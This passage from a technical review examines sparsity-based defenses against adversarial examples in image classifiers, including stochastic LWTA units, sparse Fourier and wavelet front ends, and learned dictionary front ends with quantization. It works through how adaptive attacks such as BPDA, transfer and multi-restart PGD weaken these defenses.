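$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[L(x,\xi)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x L(x,\xi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(x,\xi)\,\nabla_x \log q(\xi\mid x)\big].$$

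The first average on the right captures changes in the values that the winners pass on. The other captures changes in who wins.

In the example block, an attacker who lowers unit 1 from 2 to 1.9 and raises unit 2 from 1 to 1.1 reduces the next unit's average input by about 0.22, from 1.19 to 0.97. If the attack computes its gradient with the winner held fixed, the gradient gives a drop of only 0.10, whichever unit won. The rest of the drop, more than half, occurs because unit 1 now wins 69% of the time instead of 73%, and averaging the gradient over more draws would not recover it.

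The attack can capture this effect by differentiating through the relaxed draw, but a low temperature makes that unreliable. At τ = 0.01, only about 1% of draws in the example block are close enough to a tie to carry much gradient through the choice, and on those draws the gradient is very large. An average over 20 draws would include such a near-tie about one time in five, so it would usually miss the effect and occasionally exaggerate it enormously. Some of these errors cancel across thousands of blocks, but the resulting gradient may still point in a poor direction. Panousis and colleagues don't say what temperature the attacks used or whether the gradients passed through the draws.

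An attacker could avoid the problem by using BPDA with a smoother substitute. One candidate multiplies each unit's value by its probability of winning, which gives (1.46, 0.27) in the example. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) uses a similar method for training, with a hard winner in the forward pass and the gradient of softmax in the backward pass. A substitute gradient broke stochastic activation pruning, but it is unknown whether one would break LWTA.

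Panousis and colleagues also didn't average over nearby images, which the smoothing attacks on k-WTA did. There is less reason to do so here, since the chance of each unit winning changes gradually and the average output doesn't jump as it does in k-WTA. Still, Eustratiadis and colleagues found rough loss surfaces in four randomized defenses that their designers had already tested with EOT, and smoothing reduced the accuracy of one of them from 58.6% to 37.6% on CIFAR-10. They didn't test stochastic LWTA.

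### Predicting from a single draw

The later paper's networks classify each image from one random draw. The earlier networks averaged the outputs of five draws, and using more than five gave no improvement. Using a single draw makes robustness harder to measure, and the error can count against the defense as well as for it. AutoAttack counts an attack as successful if the network makes one mistake, and a random network is more likely to make a mistake the more often it is checked, so repeated checks can understate robustness.

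The same rule can also overstate robustness, because AutoAttack may keep a perturbation that worked once by luck. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) examined defenses that clean images with a random denoising process. When its evaluation checked each perturbation 20 times and kept the most damaging one, the measured accuracy of one defense fell from 57.8% to 46.9%. For the LWTA networks, the two errors could partly cancel, and the published tables don't show which is larger. *Stochastic Security* recommends defining the classifier as the average over many draws and judging attacks against that average, which would remove most of the ambiguity.

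### The state of independent testing

*Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* appeared at a workshop on Bayesian deep learning. Its code has been in a public archive with the paper since 2021, so outsiders can test the defense. The defense is not on the RobustBench leaderboard, which bans randomized classifiers.

The group moved on to other uses of the units. *Competing Mutual Information Constraints with Stochastic Competition-based Activations for Learning Diversified Representations* (2022) used them to make a network's internal representations more varied. *Stochastic Deep Networks with Linear Competing Units for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2022) applied them to networks that learn new tasks from few examples, and *DISCOVER* (2023) used the position-wise version to make vision networks easier to interpret. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for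 Data Analysis* (2022), a review by Cheng, Yin and colleagues, reprinted the 2021 robustness results, but two of the defense's designers co-wrote the review, so it is not independent confirmation.

Results for other random defenses are a reason to test LWTA networks with stronger attacks. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found AutoAttack much weaker than a tailored attack on networks that randomly transform their input, even with averaging over ten draws. Boytsov (2025) built a random ensemble that kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack, both at ε = 8/255. That ensemble has a different design, so its results aren't direct evidence about LWTA, but they show that a random network can score above 82.6% under AutoAttack with little real robustness.

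A useful next experiment would fix the random numbers behind the draws and reveal them to the attacker. The diffusion study did this for one of its defenses, and accuracy fell from 47.3% to 16.8%. If an LWTA network's accuracy stayed near 80% under this test, its robustness would come from something other than the attacker's uncertainty. A large fall would show that the robustness depends on hidden draws, but it wouldn't prove the defense broken, because a real attacker wouldn't know them. Determining whether the defense is broken would require attacking the network's average prediction, with a smooth substitute for the draw and enough samples to give a stable gradient.

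## Fixed sparse transforms placed before the classifier

A designer can also make the picture sparse before it reaches the network. A fixed transform describes the picture as a weighted sum of standard patterns, such as waves of different frequencies. A preprocessor keeps only the few largest weights (coefficients), rebuilds the picture from them and passes it to an ordinary classifier. In 2018 two groups each proposed a defense of this kind and supported it with theorems. Tramèr and colleagues broke one of them, the robust sparse Fourier transform, by changing no more pixels than it takes to fool an undefended network. Only its designers seem to have attacked the other, a sparsifying front end, and their attacks reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits to 61%.

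### Separating the picture from the changed pixels

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, wanted to stop ℓ0 attacks on up to t pixels. A natural picture is roughly a sum of a few wave patterns, each covering the whole picture. A few changed pixels are the opposite, since reproducing a single bright dot takes a great many waves. An attacked picture y should therefore split into two sparse parts,

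$$y = Fc + e,$$

where the columns of F are the wave patterns, c has at most k nonzero coefficients, and e is nonzero at no more than t pixels. A picture of n pixels gives n equations for 2n unknowns, which normally have infinitely many solutions. If k and t are small enough, though, only one solution is this sparse.

Bafna and colleagues searched for it with iterative hard thresholding. The method starts with c and e at zero and repeats two updates, each using the values from the previous round:

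$$c_{\text{new}} = H_k\big(F^\top(y - e)\big), \qquad e_{\text{new}} = H_t\big(y - Fc\big).$$

Here $H_k$ keeps the k entries largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. One update removes the suspected tampering from the attacked image and finds the k strongest waves in what is left. The other compares the attacked image with the image rebuilt from those waves and treats the t largest differences as tampering.

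For example, suppose every pixel in a four-pixel picture starts at brightness 4, and the attacker raises the first to 12. One of the transform's patterns is uniform brightness, and k = t = 1.

| Round | Rebuilt brightness of every pixel | Estimated tampering at the first pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 4.125 | 8.25 |

Plain compression would stop after round 1, leaving the tampering spread over the whole picture. Each further round halves the error, bringing the results closer to the true values, 4 and 8.

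### What the recovery theorem covers

The theorem in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* bounds the difference between the recovered coefficients and the k largest coefficients of the clean picture. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, pointed out that its statement omits a condition that the proof needs, which limits t to a constant times n/k. They worked out the constants for their own version, which requires

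$$27\,c_F\,k\,t < n,$$

where $c_F$ is at least 1 and depends on the transform.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and Bafna and colleagues kept 40 coefficients. Since 27 × 40 is 1,080, which exceeds 784, this condition fails even for a single changed pixel. To stay within the theorem's limits when checking the recovery error on MNIST, Dhaliwal and Hambrook could keep only four coefficients and change at most three pixels. They also proved a version that allows somewhat larger k and t, but its error bound is more than twice the size of the attack.

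The experiments went far beyond these limits. Bafna and colleagues reported 77.7% accuracy on MNIST when the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which picks the pixels with the most influence on the class scores, could change 55 pixels. Under the ℓ0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, they reported 72.8%. Dhaliwal and Hambrook reported 90.1% and 84.2% on MNIST under the same two attacks, which changed 17 and 15 pixels on average. They suggested that recovery may work for most images and perturbations even outside the limits within which the theorem guarantees it for all of them. That may be true, but an attacker can search for the cases where recovery fails.

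### The 2020 attack

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the original tests built adversarial examples against the classifier alone, then ran them through the preprocessor. This measures how well the preprocessor cleans up attacks that were not designed to defeat it. They also doubted that any defense could achieve the claimed accuracy with 55 pixels changed, because earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels of an MNIST digit can make people read it as a different digit.

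Gradients can be computed through the defense of Bafna and colleagues, although they had called it non-differentiable. Each round consists of linear transforms and a selection, and the gradient passes through the selected entries unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the preprocessor so that software could compute its gradient, joined it to the classifier, and ran the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack on the combination without further changes. This attack repeatedly searches for an adversarial example by gradient descent and then freezes some pixels at their original values, so that fewer and fewer pixels change.

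The median adversarial example changed 14.8 pixels, against 15 in earlier results for an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues accepted any wrong label instead of trying each wrong class, which made the attack ten times faster but meant it changed more pixels. They did not report accuracy at 55 pixels, but it must be below roughly 50%, and is probably far lower, because about half the pictures had adversarial examples with fewer than 15 changed pixels.

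Ordinary gradient descent worked poorly against the k-WTA activation, which also selects the largest entries, probably because its output jumps by larger amounts when the selection changes. When two of the transform's coefficients near the cut-off swap places, the reconstructed image loses one of its weakest patterns and gains another equally weak one. These swaps happen only in the preprocessor, whereas k-WTA units swap at substantial values in every layer.

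### Why recovering the signal did not protect the classifier

The theorem bounds the distance between the recovered picture and a compressed version of the clean one. For robustness, the classifier would also have to give the same answer for every picture within that distance, which is the original problem of adversarial examples under a different norm. A reviewer of the paper made this objection in the published NIPS reviews (2018), before the attack existed. Since recovery is only approximate in the ℓ∞ norm, and classifiers have adversarial examples in that norm, the reviewer expected an attacker who knew the defense to succeed. Bafna and colleagues also acknowledged that adversarial examples might remain near the recovered picture.

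The theorems' error bounds are also large. In Dhaliwal and Hambrook's MNIST check, the actual ℓ2 error averaged 0.19, but the guaranteed bound averaged about 10.2. A typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 length of about 9.4, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the recovered image resembles the digit. The actual errors were small because the changes were random in position and value.

They also proved a guarantee against ℓ2 attacks for a different recovery method, basis pursuit. If the attacker moves a picture by a distance η, the recovered coefficients lie within 6η of the correct ones, which is a looser bound than the η that holds with no preprocessing.

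Dhaliwal and Hambrook thought that basis pursuit would be hard for an attacker to reverse-engineer, and noted an earlier suggestion to start iterative hard thresholding from a random point. Random starts are unlikely to help much where the guarantee applies, because the starting point matters less with every round. Recovery-based defenses continued to appear after the 2020 attack. *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (2021) switches between recovery methods based on the remaining error, and reports high accuracy against white-box attacks.

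### How a sparsifying front end limits an ℓ∞ attack

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues defended against attackers who make small changes to every pixel. Their front end computes the picture's N coefficients in a wavelet basis, a set of orthogonal patterns that each cover a small area. It then rebuilds the picture from the K largest coefficients, without iterating or trying to identify the tampering.

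They analysed it for a linear classifier, which decides by comparing the score w·x with a threshold. Without a front end, the worst perturbation shifts the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ adds up the sizes of the weights, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' sum. Now let the patterns be $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_N$, each of length 1, and let S be the set of K coefficients that the front end keeps, known as the support. Suppose that the perturbation e is too weak to change S. Then only the part of e that lies along the kept patterns gets through, and the score shifts by

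$$\Delta = \sum_{k \in S} (\psi_k \cdot e)(\psi_k \cdot w) = e \cdot w_S, \qquad w_S = \sum_{k \in S} (\psi_k \cdot w)\,\psi_k.$$

An attacker who ignores the front end uses the signs of $w$. If the weights are random, independent and centered on zero, each of the $K$ terms averages $\varepsilon$ times the mean absolute weight, which gives the reduction to $K/N$. An attacker who knows the front end uses the signs of $w_S$ instead and shifts the score by $\varepsilon\|w_S\|_1$.

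Take four pixels and the patterns

$$\psi_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad \psi_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad \psi_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \psi_4 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

The classifier has weights (3, 1, 2, −2) and answers "A" when the score is above 8. A uniform picture (4, 4, 4, 4) scores 16. It uses only ψ₁, so a front end with K = 1 leaves it unchanged. With ε = 1.5, the attacker can achieve the following:

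| Situation | Perturbation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No front end | −1.5 × (1, 1, 1, −1) | 4 | wrong |
| Front end, attacker ignores it | −1.5 × (1, 1, 1, −1) | 13 | right |
| Front end, attacker knows it | −1.5 × (1, 1, 1, 1) | 10 | right |

The ignorant attacker loses three-quarters of the damage, as K/N = 1/4 predicts, and the informed one loses half.

The advantage of knowing the front end can be larger in bigger pictures. Suppose that N = 784, K = 27, and the weights are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The shifts in the score, as multiples of ε, are then roughly:

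| Situation | Shift | Share of the undefended shift |
|---|---|---|
| No front end | 626 | 100% |
| Attacker ignores the front end | 22 | 3% |
| Attacker knows it, and each pattern covers its own 16 pixels | 86 | 14% |
| Attacker knows it, and each pattern covers the whole picture | 116 | 19% |

Marzi and colleagues preferred wavelets to cosine waves because a local pattern gives the attacker fewer pixel changes to add up. A pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 1, spread evenly over s pixels, has an ℓ1 norm of √s. An informed attacker can still do four times as much damage as expected from K/N.

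### When the attack changes the support

The derivation depends on the support staying the same. An ℓ∞ attack can move a coefficient by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its pattern. If λ is the smallest kept coefficient, ignoring sign, the support is therefore safe whenever

$$\lambda > 2\varepsilon \max_k \|\psi_k\|_1,$$

since the attacker can't then lower a kept coefficient and raise a dropped one by enough to make them swap. The uniform picture passes, because λ = 8 and the right-hand side is 6.

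The picture (5, 5, 3, 3) equals 8ψ₁ + 2ψ₂ and scores 20. With K = 2, its smallest kept coefficient is only 2, so the support is no longer guaranteed to stay the same at ε = 1.5. If it did stay the same, the attacker could lower the score by at most 6. But the perturbation (−1.5, 0, −1.5, 1.5) changes the four coefficients from 8, 2, 0 and 0 to 7.25, 1.25, −2.25 and 0.75. The front end then discards ψ₂, which belongs to the picture, and keeps ψ₃, which the attacker introduced. The score falls by 12.25, slightly more than the 12 that the best attack could achieve with no front end.

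Gopalakrishnan and colleagues ran into this kind of failure when testing a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 3 and 7. With 2% of the coefficients kept and ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they reported 98.4% accuracy against the ignorant attacker and 95.4% against the informed one, compared with 0.25% without the front end. At larger ε, or with more coefficients kept, the informed attack became weaker than the ignorant one because it was based on the clean image's support, which the perturbation had changed. They fixed the attack by recomputing the support at every step.

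### Tests on neural networks

A network built from ReLU and max-pooling units is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so the analysis also applies to perturbations that switch few of them. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used this to design another attack, which treats the network as linear, computes how far the perturbation could close the gap between each wrong class and the right one, and chooses the most promising wrong class.

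They tested a four-layer network on all ten MNIST digits with ε = 0.2, keeping 3.5% of the wavelet coefficients and retraining the network on the reconstructed images. The front end lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to 99.0%. For each attack, they tried up to three ways of getting a gradient through the front end: BPDA with the identity function, projecting the gradient onto the wavelets kept for the current image, and refining that projection repeatedly. The table gives the most damaging result for each attack.

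| Attack | No defense | Front end |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 42.0% | 85.4% |
| Locally linear attack | 28.4% | 78.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method, repeated | 6.3% | 75.0% |
| Locally linear attack, repeated | 7.4% | 74.4% |
| Momentum iterative method | 7.0% | 73.6% |
| PGD, best of 100 random starts | 5.1% | 61.0% |

These are better tests than the sparse Fourier transform had received, since every attack took the front end into account. Still, accuracy fell as the attacks improved. An earlier workshop paper, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), had reported 84.0% accuracy with a similar front end at the larger limit of ε = 0.25, using a one-step attack. Random restarts also lowered accuracy substantially, and the results do not show that 100 were enough. The three versions of PGD left accuracies of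 64.6%, 65.5% and 61.0%, and combining them would probably leave less.

The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack cut accuracy to 0.9%, but 94% of its adversarial images exceeded the ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. The attack was not constrained to that limit, so this result doesn't refute the claim. No other group appears to have published an attack on the front end, although its code is public. Its designers tested it only on MNIST.

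If 61.0% is close to the true robust accuracy, the front end provides some protection, but less than adversarial training. *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs* (Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reports 86.7% accuracy on MNIST for an adversarially trained network of similar size, under PGD with 20 restarts and the larger limit of ε = 0.3.

Changes in the support don't seem to explain most of the failures. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that the support stayed largely the same for most attacked pictures, and that it changed about as much where the defense succeeded as where it failed. The wavelet patterns are also perpendicular, so they don't interfere with each other. The perturbation can pass through the coefficients that the front end keeps. Bakiskan and colleagues, some of whom had designed the front end, reached the same diagnosis in 2020. Thresholds stop a small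 perturbation from activating a weak coefficient, but a strong coefficient carries it through to the classifier. They therefore added quantization, which rounds each coefficient to one of a few levels. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) combined quantization with patterns learned from data.

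## Learned dictionaries with top-coefficient selection and quantization

Can Bakiskan, Metehan Cekic, Ahmet Dundar Sezer and Upamanyu Madhow, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, built a front end that represents images with patterns learned from photographs instead of fixed wavelets, and keeps only the signs of the strongest coefficients. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* describes a randomized version, and *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes a deterministic one. Under the researchers' own attacks, the deterministic version kept 37.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, about six points less than adversarial training. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published an attack on either version, so their robustness remains unconfirmed.

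### From patches to signs

The front end cuts a picture into overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels, each containing 48 numbers, and compares every patch with a dictionary of 500 atoms. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is called overcomplete. The designers learned the atoms from clean training pictures, without using the labels, by solving

$$\min_{D,\,\alpha} \sum_{x} \Big( \tfrac12 \|x - D\alpha_x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\alpha_x\|_1 \Big),$$

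where x is a patch, the columns of D are the atoms (each of length 1), and $\alpha_x$ is the patch's sparse code. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few atoms.

Once the dictionary is finished, the front end doesn't search for sparse codes. It simply projects the patch onto each atom, which gives 500 coefficients $a_l = d_l \cdot x$. It keeps the T coefficients that are largest in absolute value, deletes any that fall below a threshold, and replaces the rest with their signs:

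$$c_l = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(a_l)\,\|d_l\|_1 & \text{if } a_l \text{ is in the top } T \text{ and } |a_l| \ge \beta\,\varepsilon\,\|d_l\|_1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The deterministic version uses T = 15 and β = 3, so at most 3% of the coefficients remain. The factor $\|d_l\|_1$ in the output is a fixed weight for each atom. A small convolutional network, the decoder, turns the codes into an array the size of the original image, and an ordinary classifier classifies that array. In the main 2020 design, the decoder and classifier train together on clean images, and the decoder may produce whatever helps the classifier, even if it doesn't look like the original.

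Five hundred unit vectors in 48 dimensions must overlap, with a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.137. Unlike iterative inference, projection does not correct for this overlap, so an atom can get a large coefficient merely because it resembles another atom that is actually present. Any protection the front end gives must therefore come from something other than reduced overlap.

### Which coefficients an attacker can change

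Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation e, with no entry larger than ε in absolute value. The coefficient of atom d then changes by

$$|d \cdot e| \;\le\; \sum_i |d_i|\,|e_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |d_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|d\|_1.$$

The attacker reaches this bound by matching the signs of e to those of d, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' sum. The threshold is β times the same quantity, so it is higher for atoms whose coefficients the attacker can change more.

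Take an atom whose 48 entries are all +0.144 or −0.144. Its ℓ1 norm is 6.93, so at ε = 8/255 an attacker can shift its coefficient by at most 0.217, and the threshold is 0.65. If the atom keeps its place in the top T, the possible outcomes are:

| Clean coefficient | Clean output | Range under attack | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.08 to 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.33 to 0.77 | 0 or + |
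| 0.75 | + | 0.53 to 0.97 | 0 or + |
| 1.00 | + | 0.78 to 1.22 | + |

Only coefficients between 0.43 and 0.87, or between −0.87 and −0.43, can cross a threshold. None can change sign, because that would take a shift of at least 1.30. The designers set β above 1 to guarantee this, though any value above one half would be enough.

The selection of the top T has no such margin. The attack can't push a coefficient of 1.00 across the threshold, but it can make that coefficient drop out of the top T by lowering it and raising another. The attacker can't move all 500 coefficients freely, since they depend on only 48 numbers and neighbouring patches share pixels. The bound therefore limits the change in one coefficient, but doesn't determine how many can change at once or whether the classifier's output will change.

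Bakiskan and colleagues had described the ideal case in their earlier work on a polarizing front end. If the clean outputs of a filter w form clusters more than $2\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ apart, rounding each output to its cluster removes every permitted perturbation. They trained filters to push outputs away from the thresholds, but some outputs always remained between clusters. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the defense's accuracy under PGD was 44.5% at ε = 0.1, compared with 74.1% for adversarial training.

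### A transfer attack that beat the white-box attacks

The 2020 version kept the top 50 coefficients of each patch and then dropped each one with 95% probability, leaving 2.5 on average before thresholding. It also averaged the classifier's output over ten random draws. The designers hoped that a decoder trained on such codes would tolerate an attacker removing a coefficient, and that the random dropping would usually remove any coefficient the attacker had promoted.

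They attacked it using 20 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 40 draws per step. The gradient passed through whichever coefficients survived selection and dropout. For the reduction to signs, they tried BPDA with the identity function and with a smooth staircase,

$$f(a) = \frac{\|d\|_1}{2}\left[\tanh\!\Big(\frac{a-\theta}{\sigma}\Big) + \tanh\!\Big(\frac{a+\theta}{\sigma}\Big)\right], \qquad \theta = \beta\varepsilon\|d\|_1.$$

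The derivative of this function is large near the thresholds and almost zero for strong coefficients, so it directs the attack at the coefficients that can change. With the identity function, the attacker wastes effort on coefficients that are out of reach. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.06% |
| White-box, identity substitute | 63.72% |
| White-box, smooth substitute | 61.28% |
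| Transfer from an adversarially trained classifier | 57.76% |
| Transfer from a copy with a different decoder | 39.53% |

Even adversarial examples made without using the front end fooled the network more often than the white-box attacks did, which is strong evidence of faulty gradients by Carlini and colleagues' standard. For the last attack, the designers kept the encoder but trained a new decoder to reproduce the original picture. This encoder and decoder together return roughly their input, so BPDA can treat the pair as the identity when computing gradients and avoid the steps that are hard to differentiate. Examples made this way lowered the defended network's accuracy by a further 22 points.

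The designers suggest that an attack works by changing which coefficients are in the top T, and that a decoder that reproduces the picture gives the attacker better guidance. Their measurements support the first claim, since the transfer attack corrupted a larger share of the patches. The result also means that the gradient through the original decoder was a poor guide for the attacker. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues wrote in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, a shorter paper on the same defense, that the success of their own transfer attack showed a need for more research on adaptive attacks.

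Extra computation hardly strengthened this attack. Accuracy was 38.93% with 100 steps, 39.25% with 100 draws and 39.38% with ten restarts. The attack had probably converged, but a transfer attack can converge on examples that work better against the copy than against the target. Adversarially trained networks with the same classifier retained 42% to 46% accuracy.

The front end compared more favorably on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs at 160 × 160 pixels. At ε = 8/255, it kept 65.45% accuracy, while standard adversarial training kept 53.32% and TRADES kept 59.46%. The designers note that the small training set, only 9,469 pictures, may have limited how well adversarial training worked.

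### What quantization adds and what sparsity adds

The designers removed one component at a time and retrained the network:

| Version | Clean | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| No threshold or reduction to signs | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| No random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| No top-T selection | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

Thresholding and quantization add 23 points of accuracy under the white-box attack, but only 1.6 points under the stronger attack on each version. The true gain may be even smaller, because the best transfer examples in the first two rows came from a copy without quantization, which resembles the second version more closely than the first. Without quantization, the white-box and transfer attacks give almost the same accuracy, as expected if quantization had been spoiling the gradients. The gap between the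 attacks is larger in the third row, where the white-box attack reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points and the transfer attack reduced it by 42.

Quantization replaces many small errors with fewer large ones. If the front end passes on a coefficient of 2.00 unchanged, an attacker can lower it to 1.78, and many such changes can add up in the classifier. Keeping only the coefficient's sign prevents this. But it also gives a coefficient of 0.75 the same weight as one of 2.00, so an attacker who deletes the smaller one changes the next layer's input as much as if they had deleted the larger one.

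The same trade-off occurs inside networks. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, rounded the activations of a wide ResNet to save computation. With five bits per activation, clean accuracy was 94.7%, almost the same as at full precision, but accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at eight brightness steps fell from 39.3% to 30.2%. Rounding the first layer's activations to three bits shrank the effect of perturbations up to about three brightness steps and enlarged the effect of bigger ones. Perturbations grow as they pass through an ordinary network, so most are too large for rounding to remove by the time they reach later layers. When Lin and colleagues added a training penalty against this growth, five-bit rounding helped slightly, raising accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 51.8%. The attack takes only one step, so these results provide little evidence of robust accuracy.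 The Santa Barbara front end should benefit more from quantization because it quantizes before any layer has amplified the perturbation, but the measured benefit against the transfer attack was still small.

Sparsity seems to matter more in the ablation. Top-T selection raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 16 points, though it also raised clean accuracy by 14. The share of correct answers that survived the attack rose from 36% to 49%. But a separate experiment shows that sparsity alone is not a sufficient explanation. The designers trained an autoencoder that keeps 50 of 500 channels, the same proportion as their top-T step, but with filters learned for classification instead of a dictionary learned from patches. Its accuracy was 91.33% on clean inputs and 0.06% under white-box attack. Accuracy under attack was 0.08% for a classifier with 95% random dropping in a widened first layer,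 and zero for one that blurred its input.

The difference may arise because atoms learned by sparse reconstruction produce a few large coefficients for a typical patch, whereas the first-layer filters of an ordinary classifier mostly give values near zero. Deleting weak coefficients would then lose less of the image, and the remaining ones would be harder for a perturbation to displace. This would also explain why randomness was unnecessary. With a single coefficient per patch and no random dropping, the front end kept 39.42% accuracy under the transfer attack, almost the same as the full design.

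### The deterministic version

The 2021 version has no random dropping, so the attacker no longer needs to average over draws. The designers again tried several BPDA substitutes for the reduction to signs. They also changed how the gradient passes through top-T selection. The sixteenth-ranked coefficient normally receives no gradient because it doesn't contribute to the output, although a small change might bring it into the top 15. They therefore kept 15 coefficients in the forward pass but let the gradient through the top 30, so that the attack could account for coefficients just below the cut-off.

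They ran PGD with 10 and with 100 random restarts, and once for 1,000 steps from a single start. They also tried averaged gradients and two black-box attacks: ZOO and HopSkipJump, which uses only the final label. They plotted accuracy against ε too, a check missing from the original k-WTA paper. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack limit | Adversarial training | Front end |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 43.27% | 37.33% |
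| ℓ2 | 52.09% | 60.47% |
| ℓ1 | 19.98% | 47.13% |

The front end's clean accuracy was 85.45%, more than five points higher than the 2020 version's. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 results are the best argument for using it, because adversarial training against one kind of perturbation often protects poorly against another.

It is plausible that the front end does well against ℓ2 attacks. A perturbation can shift a patch's coefficient by at most the perturbation's ℓ2 length within that patch, so matching the 0.217 shift in the earlier example takes a length of at least 0.217. An ℓ∞ attacker at ε = 8/255 can do this in all 64 non-overlapping patches of a CIFAR-10 picture, but an attacker with RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5 can do it in only five. A threshold set for the ℓ∞ attack therefore leaves a wide margin against ℓ2 attacks of that size. This argument doesn't establish that the measured accuracies are close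 to the true ones.

The large effect of restarts is a reason for doubt. On a smooth loss surface, PGD runs from different starting points tend to end up with similar results, so extra runs add little. But suppose each run has a 3% chance of fooling a particular picture. Ten runs will succeed 26% of the time, and a hundred runs 95% of the time. If the chance is 0.3%, even a hundred runs will fail about three times out of four. So when going from 10 to 100 restarts makes a big difference, a hundred restarts probably still miss adversarial examples for other pictures. In the 2020 tests, by contrast, ten restarts improved the transfer attack by only 0.15 points.

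ZOO fooled the network on only 7% of pictures, which is weak evidence of robustness. Reducing the coefficients to signs makes the whole network piecewise constant, so ZOO's tiny changes usually leave the output unchanged. Averaged gradients miss any jumps that the backward pass doesn't model, as with k-WTA. The published tests don't appear to include Square Attack or the smoothed finite differences that broke k-WTA. They also don't appear to repeat the 2020 transfer attack, with its picture-reproducing decoder, as the main test, even though it was far stronger than the white-box attack on the earlier version.

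### Sparse, strong activations inside the network

The group later moved the idea from the front end into the classifier. In *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022) changed the first six blocks of VGG-16, an older image network. During training, an extra term in the loss strengthens the most active tenth of the filters at each position and weakens the others. The network then divides each activation by a measure of average activity, so strong responses suppress weak ones, and a threshold keeps the top 20% of each filter's outputs.

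At ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, AutoAttack left this network with 21.5% accuracy and an ordinary VGG-16 with 10.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 87.3%. Cekic and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks gave the attacker no additional benefit and concluded that gradient masking didn't explain the gain in robustness. Removing the threshold cut accuracy under attack to 3.7%, and removing the extra training term cut it to 8.8%, both below the ordinary network's 10.4%.

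Puranik, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robustness via Tilted Exponential Layer*, got better results by changing only the first layer. They trained its filters to match common patterns in the input, and used a softmax across the filters to make them compete at each position. Adding the components one at a time gave these accuracies under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255:

| First layer | Clean | AutoAttack |
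|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 10.2% |
| With thresholding | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| With thresholding and softmax | 90.0% | 24.5% |
| With both and the new training objective | 88.1% | 42.0% |

Thresholding alone added six points, and learning filters that respond strongly to the input added 17.5 on top of the other changes. Puranik and colleagues compare the thresholding step to stochastic activation pruning. They acknowledge that stochastic activation pruning had been broken, but argue that their training objective and softmax provide what it lacked. This fits the evidence from the dictionary front end, where sparsity helped only when combined with suitable patterns.

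The gains are still modest compared with adversarial training, which reached 72.8% on the same architecture at the same limit. Combining the two methods lowered that figure to 66.8% but raised accuracy under an ℓ1 attack from 51.3% to 64.5%. Neither paper reports AutoAttack results at 8/255, so they don't show whether the front end's 37.33% would hold up under a similar test.

### The absence of outside tests

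*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can automatically break defenses from 46 papers with working code. The collection includes k-WTA and stochastic activation pruning but not the dictionary front end. Most candidate papers were left out because their code wouldn't run after a few hours' work or because they resembled others, so the front end's absence isn't evidence for or against its robustness.

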